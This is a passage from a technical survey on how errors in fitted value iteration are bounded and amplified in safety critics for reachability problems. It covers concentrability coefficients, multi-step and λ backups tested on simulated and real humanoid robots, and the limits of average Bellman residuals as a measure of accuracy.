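Now draw s₀ from a distribution ρ of starting states, and let ρ_m be the distribution of the state m steps later. The concentrability coefficient c(m) is the largest factor by which the density of ρ_m can exceed that of μ at any state, under any sequence of policies. The average of |f| over ρ_m is then at most c(m) times its average over μ. If no round has an average fitting error above φ̄,

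average value error ≤ φ̄ [c(0) + γc(1) + … + γ^{K−1}c(K−1)] + γ^K ‖V₀ − V_γ‖

El-Hajj and colleagues leave bounds of this kind for their operator to future work. The one-step inequality also holds for their operator, so this part of the argument applies there too. One would still need to work out how many samples make φ̄ small.

For ordinary rewards, Munos and Szepesvári carry the analysis through to the policy and the sample size. With enough samples and rounds, the average loss of the greedy policy is at most slightly more than

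2γ/(1−γ)² × C^{1/p} × (inherent Bellman error)

where p is the power in the fit (2 for least squares) and C is a weighted average of the c(m). A higher power penalises large errors more and reduces the effect of C. If C is 10,000, the multiplier C^{1/p} is 100 for p = 2 and about 3.2 for p = 8. But the part of their limit that comes from finite samples shrinks only as n^(−1/(2p+2)), where n is the number of samples. Halving it takes 64 times as many samples for p = 2 and 262,144 times as many for p = 8. They also find that a program can reuse one set of samples in every round without serious harm, and that when γ is close to one this should even be more efficient.

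The largest density ratio is a crude measure if it occurs in only a tiny region. Farahmand and colleagues replace it with the average of the squared ratio over the training distribution μ. Suppose μ is uniform, and 2% of the future states fall in 0.01% of the region while the rest are spread evenly over the whole region. The largest ratio is about 201, but the average squared ratio is only 5. For a least-squares fit, the multiplier is the square root of the measure used, so it falls from about 14 to 2.2.

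### Deterministic dynamics

Most reachability problems have deterministic dynamics, which can make the coefficients very large. If the system starts from a single state, its state after m steps is also a single point, which has no density, so c(m) is infinite. The starting states must be spread out for the bound to be finite. Munos and Szepesvári's simpler assumption, that the next state always has a bounded density relative to μ, excludes deterministic systems. Their weaker assumption requires only that c(m) not grow too fast.

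Suppose a system on a line moves a tenth of the way towards its resting point at every step, and μ and ρ are both uniform between −1 and 1. Each step shrinks the occupied interval by a factor of 0.9 and multiplies the density by 1/0.9, so after 50 steps the density is 194 times its initial value. At γ = 0.99, the term for m steps is γ^m c(m) = 1.1^m, so the sum diverges as the number of rounds grows.

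| Rounds | Multiplier of the average fitting error | Multiplier of the largest fitting error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.9 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 1,164 | 39.5 |
| 100 | about 138,000 | 63.4 |

The sum converges only if γ is below 0.9. Munos and Szepesvári call their requirement a weak stability condition, but this system fails it because it is stable in the everyday sense, with every path coming to rest at the same point. Damping and friction have the same effect in real machines.

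The true value error need not grow like this, since the last column still applies. The average error contains too little information about the states where the paths end up. After 50 steps every path is within 0.0052 of the resting point, but only about 0.5% of the training states are that close. A fit could be off by 1 at all of those states and still have an average error of about 0.005. The obvious remedy is to put more training states near the resting point.

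In such a system, the average-error bound depends mainly on the first rounds, because the weights 1.1^m are largest for the oldest errors, whereas the bound that uses the largest errors depends mainly on the last rounds. Early errors fade in the average-error bound only if c(m) grows more slowly than γ^m shrinks.

A policy can concentrate states even if the dynamics do not. Suppose a robot on a long row of cells can move one cell left, one cell right, or stay. In m steps, a policy can move all the probability from 2m+1 cells into one, so c(m) = 2m+1 if μ and ρ are uniform. At γ = 0.99, the sum of γ^m c(m) approaches 19,900, compared with a factor of 100 in the bound that uses the largest error. The policies that matter in the proof mix greedy and optimal actions and might never concentrate states this way, but nobody knows the optimal actions in advance.

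The coefficients can be large even if the training data match the system's behaviour exactly. Xie and Jiang consider a long deterministic chain with no choices, where the training distribution gives the state at step t weight (1−γ)γ^t. The system is certain to be in that state after t steps, so the density ratio is 1/((1−γ)γ^t), which is at least 100 at γ = 0.99. Each step needs its own ratio because it involves the fitting error of a different round. With the residual of one finished network, the terms combine into a single average over all steps, weighted the same way as the training data, so the ratio is 1.

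### A benchmark with two heated rooms

Random dynamics keep densities bounded, so the coefficients are finite but not necessarily small. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014) computed them for a concrete system in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*. They used undiscounted fitted value iteration to estimate the highest probability of reaching a target within a fixed number of steps without first leaving a safe set. The method fits a separate function W_k for each time step k, working backwards from the end of the horizon, where the exact function is zero.

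Let N be the number of time steps in the horizon and φ_k the average fitting error of W_k. For average absolute errors, their limit on the error at the starting state has the form

B₀ (φ₁ + Bφ₂ + B²φ₃ + … + B^{N−2}φ_{N−1}) + (sampling error of the last backup)

B₀ measures how strongly the first step can concentrate the state relative to the training distribution, and B does the same for each later step. If B is above one, the functions fitted first, which belong to the end of the horizon, have the largest weights.

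In the benchmark, the temperatures of two connected rooms must both come between 19.25 and 20.25 degrees within ten steps and stay between 17.5 and 22 degrees until then. Each room has a heater that is on or off, and random noise with a standard deviation of half a degree disturbs each temperature. In each round, the program fitted a network of 50 bell-shaped functions to 600 states, simulating 1,000 next states for each state and action. It estimated a success probability of 0.88 when both rooms start at 19 degrees.

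Haesaert and colleagues then checked the nine fitted functions on 4,000 fresh states. The average fitting errors were between 0.003 and 0.005, and their estimate of the bias from noisy maxima was in the same range. But B was 3.07, so even if every fitting error were only 0.003, the sum in brackets would pass 1 in the sixth round and reach about 35 by the ninth. Since no probability can be off by more than 1, the bound gives no information about the final answer, which may well be accurate. If the fitting error were instead at most 0.005 at every state, the errors from nine rounds would add up to at most 0.045, because averaging over next states cannot enlarge the largest error.

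Part of the factor 3.07 comes from heat loss in the rooms. At the published rates, each step shrinks areas in the space of temperatures to about 82% of their size, which raises densities by a factor of 1.22. Much of the rest comes from the definition of B, which allows a different heater setting for every starting state and is computed with the setting that concentrates density most in each case.

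Haesaert and colleagues also derive a bound that needs no test data but requires far more samples. It depends on the pseudo-dimension of the set of functions being fitted, which measures the set's flexibility. With 50 fixed bell curves, the pseudo-dimension is 50, the number of adjustable weights. For a least-squares fit with this pseudo-dimension, their formula requires about 11 billion states per round to keep the part of the error due to the finite number of states below 0.1 per round with 99% confidence, whereas the benchmark used 600. To reduce the growth of the error from round to round, they suggest choosing a training distribution that more closely resembles the system's own transitions.

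## Longer backups and their effect on error amplification

Each backup adds a new error to the learned value, so a training program can slow the build-up of error by making each backup cover more time. An n-step backup follows a path for n steps and uses the learned value only at the state where the path ends. If a fixed policy chooses the actions, the target is the worst of the n margins or the learned value after them, whichever is lower:

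min{ℓ₀, ℓ₁, …, ℓ_{n−1}, V̂(s_n)}

For a simulated F-16 jet and other systems, So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, trained critics on targets of this kind. They point out that a longer window still allows false constant solutions, so they add the usual discount. For a fixed policy, their discounted target is the result of applying T n times:

(TⁿV̂)(s₀) = min{B₀, …, B_{n−1}, (1−γ) Σ_{k<n} γ^k ℓ_k + γⁿ V̂(s_n)}

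where B_t is again the payoff for stopping at time t. Each application of T shrinks differences by a factor of γ, so Tⁿ shrinks them by γⁿ and has the same fixed point, as *AdaGamma* (2026) proves for ordinary rewards. If the n-step residual V̂ − TⁿV̂ is at most ε_n at every state, the earlier proof gives a value error of at most ε_n/(1−γⁿ). At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γⁿ) is 100 for one step, 10.5 for ten steps and 2.5 for 50.

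These factors multiply different residuals, however. The n-step residual is a sum of n differences:

V̂ − TⁿV̂ = (V̂ − TV̂) + (TV̂ − T²V̂) + … + (T^{n−1}V̂ − TⁿV̂)

If the one-step residual is at most ε, these terms are at most ε, γε, γ²ε and so on. Their sum can reach ε(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which is close to nε when γ is near one. Dividing this sum by 1−γⁿ gives ε/(1−γ) again, so with a small one-step residual, a longer backup doesn't improve the guarantee. Improving it requires training on the longer residual and measuring that residual directly.

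Measuring the multi-step residual can reveal errors that a one-step test misses. The critic for the countdown chain had a one-step residual of 0.0053 at every state, yet it classified a state 50 steps before failure as safe when failure was already unavoidable. At that state, its ten-step residual is 0.051. Its 51-step residual is 0.213, which equals the full value error because the window now includes the failure.

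In training, the benefit of longer backups depends on how well the network fits the longer targets. If the fitting error is φ for every window length n, the error bound for fitted value iteration falls from φ/(1−γ) to φ/(1−γⁿ). *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) describes the same change for ordinary rewards, an improvement of up to n times when γ is near one. A constant φ is plausible for deterministic systems, but random transitions make long targets noisier and harder to fit. Random transitions can also lower the average target, as they can with single-step backups, because a long target takes the minimum along each path before averaging.

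Experiments with ordinary rewards show how much backup length can matter. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a "combination lock", a row of states where one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. One-step and 64-step training ended with similar TD errors, but the one-step values were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the goal. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, and the one-step error rose about a thousandfold as the row grew from 512 to 4,096 states.

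Xu and colleagues also work out when errors grow more slowly than in the worst case. Residuals that average to zero and are only weakly correlated partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of steps. At γ = 0.99, independent residuals would be amplified about 7 times instead of 100 times. Residuals of the same sign add up in full, and Xu and colleagues show that a network can produce them just by shrinking all its values towards zero.

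### The actions inside the window

An n-step backup must use the best sequence of n actions to give the best achievable value. With three possible actions at each step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions. Recorded data supply only one of these, and a worse sequence can only lower the target, so the bias is pessimistic. With ordinary rewards, each poor action in the window lowers the target by its own amount. A safety target takes a minimum, so a single fatal action near the end of the window is enough to give a safe state a negative target.

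Even rare mistakes affect long windows. When Xu and colleagues replaced 0.2% of the later actions in their 64-step recordings with wrong ones, about 12% of the windows contained at least one mistake, and the 64-step values became badly wrong. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that n-step training on a long simulated maze task stopped improving at n = 4 and got worse beyond that.

Xu and colleagues therefore extend a window through a recorded action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. In their main experiments, 77% of targets covered one step and none covered more than six, yet the method beat fixed windows. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* learns safety values from two kinds of target. Half cover one step and use estimated best actions, and the other half follow the learned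 policy for a random number of steps. If the learned policy also supplies the disturbance, the long targets can be too high as well.

The problem does not arise if the goal is only to evaluate the policy that produced the recordings, because the recorded actions are that policy's own.

### A random horizon

Chen and colleagues evaluate fixed policies in this way. In λ-Reachability, the training program builds each target in three steps:

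1. Draw a window length n, where the probability of n = k is (1−λ)λ^{k−1}. The mean length is 1/(1−λ).
2. Find the worst margin m_n over the n states in the window.
3. With probability δⁿ, lower the target to V̂(s_n) if that is smaller than m_n. Otherwise ignore V̂(s_n) and use m_n alone.

The survival constant δ is below one, so long windows rely less on the learned value. Averaging over both random choices gives the operator

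(T_{λ,δ}V)(s₀) = E[δⁿ min{m_n, V(s_n)} + (1−δⁿ) m_n]

Two functions V and W can differ only in the first term, and by at most δⁿ‖V − W‖. The contraction factor is therefore the average of δⁿ:

E[δⁿ] = Σ_{k≥1} (1−λ)λ^{k−1}δ^k = (1−λ)δ/(1−λδ)

TD(λ), a standard method for ordinary rewards, has the same factor with γ in place of δ, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out. If the residual under T_{λ,δ} is at most ε, the value error against the fixed point is at most ε times

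1/(1 − E[δⁿ]) = (1−λδ)/(1−δ)

At λ = δ = 0.99 this amplification factor is 1.99. At λ = 0 it is 100, because every window then has one step and the operator becomes δ min{ℓ₀, V(s₁)} + (1−δ)ℓ₀. That is the ordinary discounted operator with γ = δ. (Chen and colleagues describe λ = 0 as the one-step method with γ = 1, which overlooks the discounting by δ.)

The fixed point still differs from the policy's true value, which is the worst margin the policy will ever meet. Whenever the program does not use V̂(s_n), the target omits all margins after the window, which can only raise the target. The remaining bias is therefore optimistic, like the discount bias. Chen and colleagues prove that this remaining bias vanishes at each state as λ approaches one.

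On the countdown chain with λ = δ = r, the fixed point k steps before failure is

1 − 2r^k(1 + (1−r)k)

At r = 0.99 and k = 50 this is −0.815, compared with −0.210 for the ordinary discounted value and −1 for the true value. The table shows the effect of λ when δ is 0.99.

| λ | Amplification factor | Exact solution calls a doomed state safe from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 69 steps before failure |
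| 0.5 | 50.5 | 70 steps |
| 0.95 | 5.95 | 90 steps |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 167 steps |

The one-step equation would need γ of about 0.9958 to keep the right sign as far back as the last row, and its amplification factor would then be 240. The longer backup therefore reduces both the bias and the amplification, but it requires long recordings of the policy.

The training loss is a poor measure of this residual because the window length is random, so even the exact solution has an expected squared error of about 0.29 at 50 steps before failure. In a deterministic system, one can compute the residual from a single long path by averaging over all window lengths n, weighted by their known probabilities.

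### Simulated humanoids

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in three tasks. On flat ground, the margin is the lower of two scaled quantities: how far the robot's base is above 0.2 metres and how far its tilt is below 45 degrees. The second task adds slopes and stairs, with a height scan of the terrain as input. In the third, balls fly at the robot every three to five seconds, and the margin also accounts for the distance to the ball and any contact.

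They first trained a walking policy for each task, then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps, with random disturbances at the start of each episode. All critics were small networks with two hidden layers, trained for 2,000 gradient steps. The λ runs used δ = 0.99 and windows of at most 200 steps. The baseline used one-step discounted targets, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. For reference, they also trained a supervised network directly on the worst margin in the rest of each recording.

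The value error in the table is the mean squared difference between the critic's value and that worst recorded margin. A miss is a state that the critic classified as safe even though the recording contained a failure at that state or later.

| Method | Flat: error | Flat: misses | Rough: error | Rough: misses | Balls: error | Balls: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.2% | 0.08 | 6.5% | 0.13 | 6.1% |
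| λ = 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 0.09 | 9.2% | 0.12 | 9.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 31.9% | 0.27 | 45.5% | 0.16 | 48.0% |
| λ = 0 | 1.00 | 47.4% | 0.39 | 60.2% | 0.18 | 59.6% |
| One-step baseline | 1.04 | 49.3% | 0.40 | 59.7% | 0.18 | 60.5% |
| Supervised | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 2.7% | 0.14 | 2.1% |

In the ball task, average error was a poor measure of safety. The baseline's error was only modestly higher than that of λ = 0.99 (0.18 versus 0.13), but it missed ten times as many unsafe states. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the error slightly but increased the number of missed unsafe states by half. The supervised network had a higher error than either but missed the fewest unsafe states.

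Chen and colleagues also measured how long before the failure the first warning came, as a share of the time from the start of the recording to the failure. This share was 98% to 100% with λ = 0.99 and about 22% for the baseline. A critic that always warned would score 100% and have no misses, so these two measures should be read alongside the value error. The results table doesn't include a false-alarm rate, although the training curves show overall classification accuracy.

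The row for λ = 0 is a useful control for the second critic. It has the same exact solution as the baseline at γ = 0.99 but used two critics instead of one. Its results are almost identical to the baseline's, so the second critic explains little of the improvement in simulation.

### Results on a real robot

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained critics in simulation for 10,000 steps and applied them to recordings made while people pushed a real G1 or threw balls at it.

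| Method | Pushes: error | Pushes: misses | Balls: error | Balls: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.19 | 20.3% | 0.48 | 30.5% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.21 | 20.3% | 0.47 | 31.8% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 18.8% | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| λ = 0 | 0.26 | 31.8% | 0.66 | 54.0% |
| One-step baseline | 0.44 | 45.2% | 0.75 | 72.2% |
| Supervised | 0.27 | 19.9% | 0.48 | 23.2% |

Long horizons helped less when people pushed the robot. Among the λ runs, λ = 0.5, with a mean window of two steps, gave the fewest misses and the earliest warnings. Chen and colleagues suggest that the balance task relies on noisy onboard sensors, so long simulated futures no longer match the real ones. Long horizons kept their advantage in the tests with balls, where a motion-capture system tracked smooth, predictable paths.

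The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret on hardware than in simulation, because the λ critics for hardware had extra loss terms that the baseline lacked, including one that directly trained the sign. These terms probably explain much of the gap between λ = 0 and the baseline (13 percentage points for pushes and 18 for balls), since the two have the same exact solution.

All these results concern fixed policies. A negative value means that this walking policy will fail, but another policy might still save the robot. The labels may also be biased because they come from finite recordings.

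### Amplification or slow propagation

In the simulations, misses fall along with the amplification factor, which fits the theory. Another possible explanation is that the baseline had too few rounds of training, since a one-step backup carries information about a failure back by only one step per round. The baseline's target network moved 5% of the way towards the critic every ten gradient steps, which amounts to about ten full copies over 2,000 steps, so the information could travel back only about ten steps. The critics initially rated every state safe, and states that the information had not reached would still look safe.

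On a path where the margin never rises, swapping λ and δ leaves the exact solution unchanged if the window has no cap. The run with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 should therefore have roughly the same bias as the one with λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5. But the first run missed 31.9% of unsafe states on flat ground and 48.0% in the ball task, while the second missed 17.5% and 22.2%. Bias in the exact solution cannot easily explain this difference, which probably arose in training. The second run had both a lower amplification factor (1.01 against 50.5) and much longer windows, so the comparison doesn't show whether the first run did worse because of error amplification or slow propagation.

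Lower amplification alone also does not guarantee fewer misses. At λ = 0.99, reducing δ from 0.99 to 0.5 nearly halves the factor, but misses on flat ground rose from 0.2% to 17.5%, as expected from the added bias. Cutting the longest window from 200 steps to 50 raises the factor from about 2.3 to 5 for states with enough recording left, but misses there barely changed.

Bellman residuals for the trained critics could distinguish between the two explanations, but Chen and colleagues do not report them. If the baseline had too few rounds, its one-step residual at γ = 0.99 should be large at the states that information about a failure had just reached, as in the earlier example with a frozen target. If error amplification was the cause, the residual should be small everywhere despite the large value error.

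## Why a small average residual does not rule out sign errors

The bounds so far need a limit on the residual at every state, but the residual reported in training and testing is usually an average over sampled states. Consider again the critic that is +1 everywhere on the countdown chain, including at the failure state. Its residual is 2 at that state and zero at all others. If the failure state makes up a share p of the data, the mean squared residual is 4p, even though the critic classifies every doomed state as safe.

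Suppose a system's episodes last 500 steps with margin +1, and one in ten ends in a failure at the last step. The failure state is then one sample in 5,000, so a critic that cannot recognise a failure has a mean squared residual of only 0.0008. A second critic, whose residual alternates between +0.03 and −0.03 from one state to the next, has a slightly higher mean squared residual of 0.0009, but its errors mostly cancel and its values never differ from V_γ by more than 0.03. Choosing the critic with the lower average residual would therefore select the first one.

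Forcing V̂ ≤ ℓ corrects the value at the failure state but moves the residual to the state just before it. The result is the earlier example, in which that state has a residual of 1.98. It is just as rare in the data as the failure state, so the average residual barely changes.

In a finite deterministic system, a small enough average residual does rule out optimistic sign errors. By the earlier argument without a discount, an unsafe state can look safe only if the undiscounted residuals along its greedy path add up to at least the depth d of the failure. A greedy path that ends in failure never visits a state twice, because it would then loop forever. So if every state makes up at least a share p of the data, the mean absolute residual is at least p times that sum, and a mean below pd rules out the error. With a million equally frequent states and failures at least 0.1 deep, this argument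 requires a mean below 10⁻⁷. In a continuous state space, a single state has zero share of the data, so the argument gives no useful threshold.

### Errors that cancel

A small average residual can also hide large value errors when no single state has an unusually large residual. Fujimoto and colleagues studied critics for a fixed policy with ordinary rewards, where the residual at a state is the value error there minus γ times the expected value error at the next state. At γ = 0.99, a V̂ that is 1 too high everywhere has a residual of 0.01, while a V̂ that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low at each state has an average absolute residual of 1, even though both are off by 1 at every state.

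The general bound limits the largest value error to 1/(1−γ) times the largest residual, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it is also at least 1/(1+γ) times as large. At γ = 0.99, the largest value error is therefore between about 0.5 and 100 times the largest residual, and this also holds for the safety operator T. They state the same range for averages over the states that the policy visits, but the average value error can exceed the upper limit. For example, in a chain that never repeats a state, with the state at step t weighted by (1−γ)γ^t, a single nonzero residual at step 500 causes value errors at that state and every earlier one. The average value error is then 501 times the average residual. The value error at the starting state is still at most 100 times the average residual.

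In the safety equation, how much of an error cancels in the residual depends on whether the lowest margin is still to come. Adding a constant c to V_γ everywhere raises the backup by γc where the next value is still below the margin after the change, so the residual there is only (1−γ)c. Where the next value was already at or above the margin, the backup does not change and the residual is c. On the countdown chain with c = 0.3, the residual is 0.003 at the states leading up to the failure and 0.3 at the failure itself. The shifted critic classifies states as safe if they are at least 43 steps before failure, compared with at least 69 for V_γ. The cancellation is therefore strongest at states leading up to a failure, where an optimistic error does the most harm.

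Fujimoto and colleagues also looked for cancellation in trained networks. They recorded one run of 1,000 steps under a fixed policy for each of five simulated robots and trained critics on that run, so the data contained every relevant transition. One critic minimised the residual directly. Another learned by regression on the recorded returns, without the Bellman equation. The table shows average absolute errors at γ = 0.99.

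| Robot | Residual minimisation: residual | Residual minimisation: value error | Regression on returns: residual | Regression on returns: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.41 | 23.39 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 5.54 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Walker | 0.16 | 8.87 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 | 16.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12 | 4.50 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On the first three robots, the critic with the lower residual had a value error 8 to 31 times as large as the other critic's. Across all five robots, the ratio of value error to residual was 38 to 77 for residual minimisation and 0.7 to 1.5 for regression. Training with a frozen target, the usual method for safety critics, gave ratios from 0.9 to 12. Minimising the residual directly tends to leave errors of the same sign at neighbouring states, which keeps the residual small.

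### Transitions that the data lack

In Xie and Jiang's two-state example, the data contained the step from s₀ to s₁ but did not determine the value at s₁. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that whenever the policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions have zero residual on every recorded transition.

Because the safety equation takes a minimum, a zero residual at s₀ forces V̂(s₀) ≤ ℓ(s₀), whereas with ordinary rewards the value can be arbitrarily high. But V̂(s₀) can still have the wrong sign. If the margin at s₀ is 1 and V̂(s₁) can be anything between −1 and 1, then at γ = 0.99 every value of V̂(s₀) from −0.98 to 1 fits the data exactly.

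Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect of missing data by collecting data from increasingly noisy versions of a policy and training critics to evaluate the original. On the half-cheetah, as the noise level rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the mean squared residual reached by residual minimisation fell from 2.02 to 0.09, while the normalised value error rose from 0.36 to 0.50. Across all networks trained this way and tested on slightly noisy data, the correlation between residual and value error was negative for every robot, between −0.46 and −0.83. On data from the policy itself, it was positive, between 0.74 and 0.99.

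Safety critics have the same problem because their data often contain few transitions close to failure, and on the countdown chain only those transitions determine the sign.

### The dispute over the average residual

Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, compared two ways of training policies on 100 random decision problems with 30 states and four actions each. One method raised the average value directly, and the other lowered the average residual of the policy's value function. They computed all gradients exactly, so sampling noise did not affect the results. They varied the mismatch between the training states and those the optimal policy visits, measured by a concentrability coefficient between 1 and 25. Residual minimisation did as well as the direct method only at a coefficient of 1. With a large mismatch it hardly improved on the initial policy,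 while the direct method did equally well at every coefficient.

Their ideal training distribution requires the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance. A safety critic's optimistic errors are easier to handle because they depend on the residuals along the critic's own greedy paths, which a tester with a simulator can generate. The average optimistic error over the starting states is at most 1/(1−γ) times the average positive residual along these paths, weighted by γ^t. Pessimistic errors depend on the residuals along the paths that are best for V_γ, and finding those paths still requires the optimal policy.

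The main defence of the average residual came from Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*. Their task was to pick the best of many trained networks using only recorded data. They prove that if every state and action makes up at least a share ψ of the data, then

root-mean-square value error ≤ (root-mean-square residual)/(√ψ (1−γ))

This carries over to the safety operator. The mean squared residual is at least ψ times the largest squared residual, so a small mean limits the largest residual, and the general bound then limits the value error. But with a million equally frequent pairs and γ = 0.99, the resulting bound on the value error is 100,000 times the root-mean-square residual, so guaranteeing a value error of at most 0.1 requires a root-mean-square residual of at most 10⁻⁶.

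Zitovsky and colleagues give three reasons why earlier studies found the residual uninformative: random transitions distorted the estimates, the data covered too few states and actions, or all the candidates had large residuals. They removed the first problem by fitting an extra network to each candidate's backup. Then they ranked 100 networks for each of 12 datasets from four Atari games. On a scale where 0% means picking the five worst networks and 100% the five best, their method averaged between 65% and 95% depending on the game. Ranking by raw squared TD error gave 47% to 87%. Their method took almost a week per dataset on six A100 processors.

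The third reason also matters for safety critics. In a small test problem, the network with the lowest residual among the poor candidates earned a return of 0.185, while another poor candidate earned 0.953. Ranking by residual became useful only once the set included networks with very small residuals. So the result does not conflict with the findings of Fujimoto and colleagues. The average residual can identify a very good network, but it does not reliably show which of two mediocre networks is better. For a deterministic system, the correction for random transitions is unnecessary, but the requirements on coverage and residual size still apply.

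Later work has mostly looked for other criteria. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) compares candidates in pairs, using a system of linear equations that the true value function satisfies, and scores each candidate by its worst comparison. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) examines three problems with this method, including amplified noise and candidates that are nearly multiples of each other, which can arise even with data from the policy itself. The pairwise comparison relies on a Bellman equation that is linear in the value, so its guarantee does not apply to one that contains a minimum.

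One could also train a second model to predict the critic's errors and subtract them. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) shows that a second model trained by temporal differences estimates the residual, not the value error. Even a perfect estimate of the residual may not be enough, since states with the same residual can have different value errors. On the countdown chain with the same residual at every state, for example, the value error grew with distance from failure.

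*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that most work on minimising the residual concerns fixed policies, and that there had been little theoretical study of the version that maximises over actions.

### Mean squares and maxima

One response is to give large residuals more weight by using an L^p norm with a larger p. This norm raises the absolute residual to the power p, averages it, and takes the p-th root. L² is the root mean square, and as p grows the norm approaches the maximum absolute residual, written L^∞. For the critic that outputs +1 everywhere, with one failure state per 5,000 samples, the norm is 0.028 at p = 2, 0.69 at p = 8 and 2 at p = ∞.

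Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, study the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. The residual here is the amount by which a network violates the differential equation. They prove that for a class of such equations with n state variables, a small L^p residual guarantees a small error if p is large enough, and that the required p grows in proportion to n. They also construct an equation for which no p up to n/4 is enough. For such p, the residual can be arbitrarily small while the error is arbitrarily large, even if the network is exactly right at the final time. In particular, p = 2 is not enough for this equation when n is 8 or more.

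The theorem covers systems with random noise and a running cost, so it does not apply directly to a safety value. The paper's experiments still show that the choice of norm affects the error in practice. They used a control problem with a known solution, in 100 and 250 dimensions. The standard method minimised the mean squared residual at random points. The paper's method first moved those points for 20 steps towards larger residuals, then reduced the residual there. In 100 dimensions, the average relative error was 3.47% with the standard method and 0.27% with the paper's method. In 250 dimensions, it was 6.74% and 0.95%.

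Simply raising the exponent p in the Lᵖ training loss did not work. In 100 dimensions, training on the L⁴ loss gave an error of 2.42%, but L⁸ gave 54% and L¹⁶ gave 113%. A network with a small L¹⁶ loss would be accurate, but the optimiser failed to find one.

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) studies a variant of DeepReach, a method that trains a network on the continuous-time safety equation. It proves that if the maximum loss of a sequence of networks goes to zero, their values converge to the true value at every state. This result does not bound the error at any particular nonzero loss. In experiments, training an already trained network for 500 more rounds on the maximum loss made it more accurate.

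*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows, for discrete time and ordinary rewards, that a small L^q residual need not imply a small L^p value error if q is less than p. Its guarantee for finite p requires next states to have a bounded probability density. Deterministic dynamics have no such density, so only the guarantee for p = ∞ applies to them, which is the uniform bound from contraction.

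They also trained Atari-playing agents with different losses and attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The table shows average scores in RoadRunner.

| Training loss | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute residual | 43,795 | 0 |
| Mean squared residual | 30,620 | 0 |
| Worst pixel change, all samples weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,760 |
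| Worst pixel change, more weight on large errors | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst pixel change, only the largest error in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Haoran Li and colleagues take the improvement from the first two rows to the fourth as evidence for the maximum norm, but the third row has most of that improvement and still averages over the batch. So searching for the worst pixel change around each sample mattered more than concentrating on the worst samples. Training only on the largest error in each batch wasted most of the data and roughly halved the score. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to continuous control and to methods that train a policy directly.

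### What smoothness adds

The counterexample at the start relied on a residual that jumps from 0 to 2 between neighbouring states. If the residual changes by at most L per unit of distance, a large residual at one state means that nearby states also have large residuals, which raises the average.

Let the data be uniform over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and suppose |e| reaches a height h at some state. At distance r from that state, |e| is still at least h − Lr. The region under its graph therefore contains a cone of height h, whose base is a ball of radius h/L. The volume of a cone is its base times its height divided by d+1. If c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, then

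mean of |e| ≥ c_d (h/L)^d × h/(d+1) = c_d h^(d+1)/((d+1)L^d)

Solving for h gives a limit on the peak:

h ≤ ((d+1) L^d × mean of |e| / c_d)^(1/(d+1))

(This assumes that the ball lies inside the cube. At a corner only a fraction 1/2^d of it does, and the mean has to be smaller by that factor.)

The table shows how small the mean residual must be to guarantee a peak below 0.01 when L = 10. This value of L is realistic. If the margin and V̂ change by at most 5 per unit of distance, and no action moves two neighbouring states farther apart, then L is at most 10.

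| Dimensions | Mean absolute residual must be below | Chance that a random sample hits the base of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 18 | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |

Nobody could verify the condition even in six dimensions, which is about the limit for grid methods. The required mean is far smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1. It would also take about 2 × 10¹⁷ random samples to expect one to land in the base of the peak.

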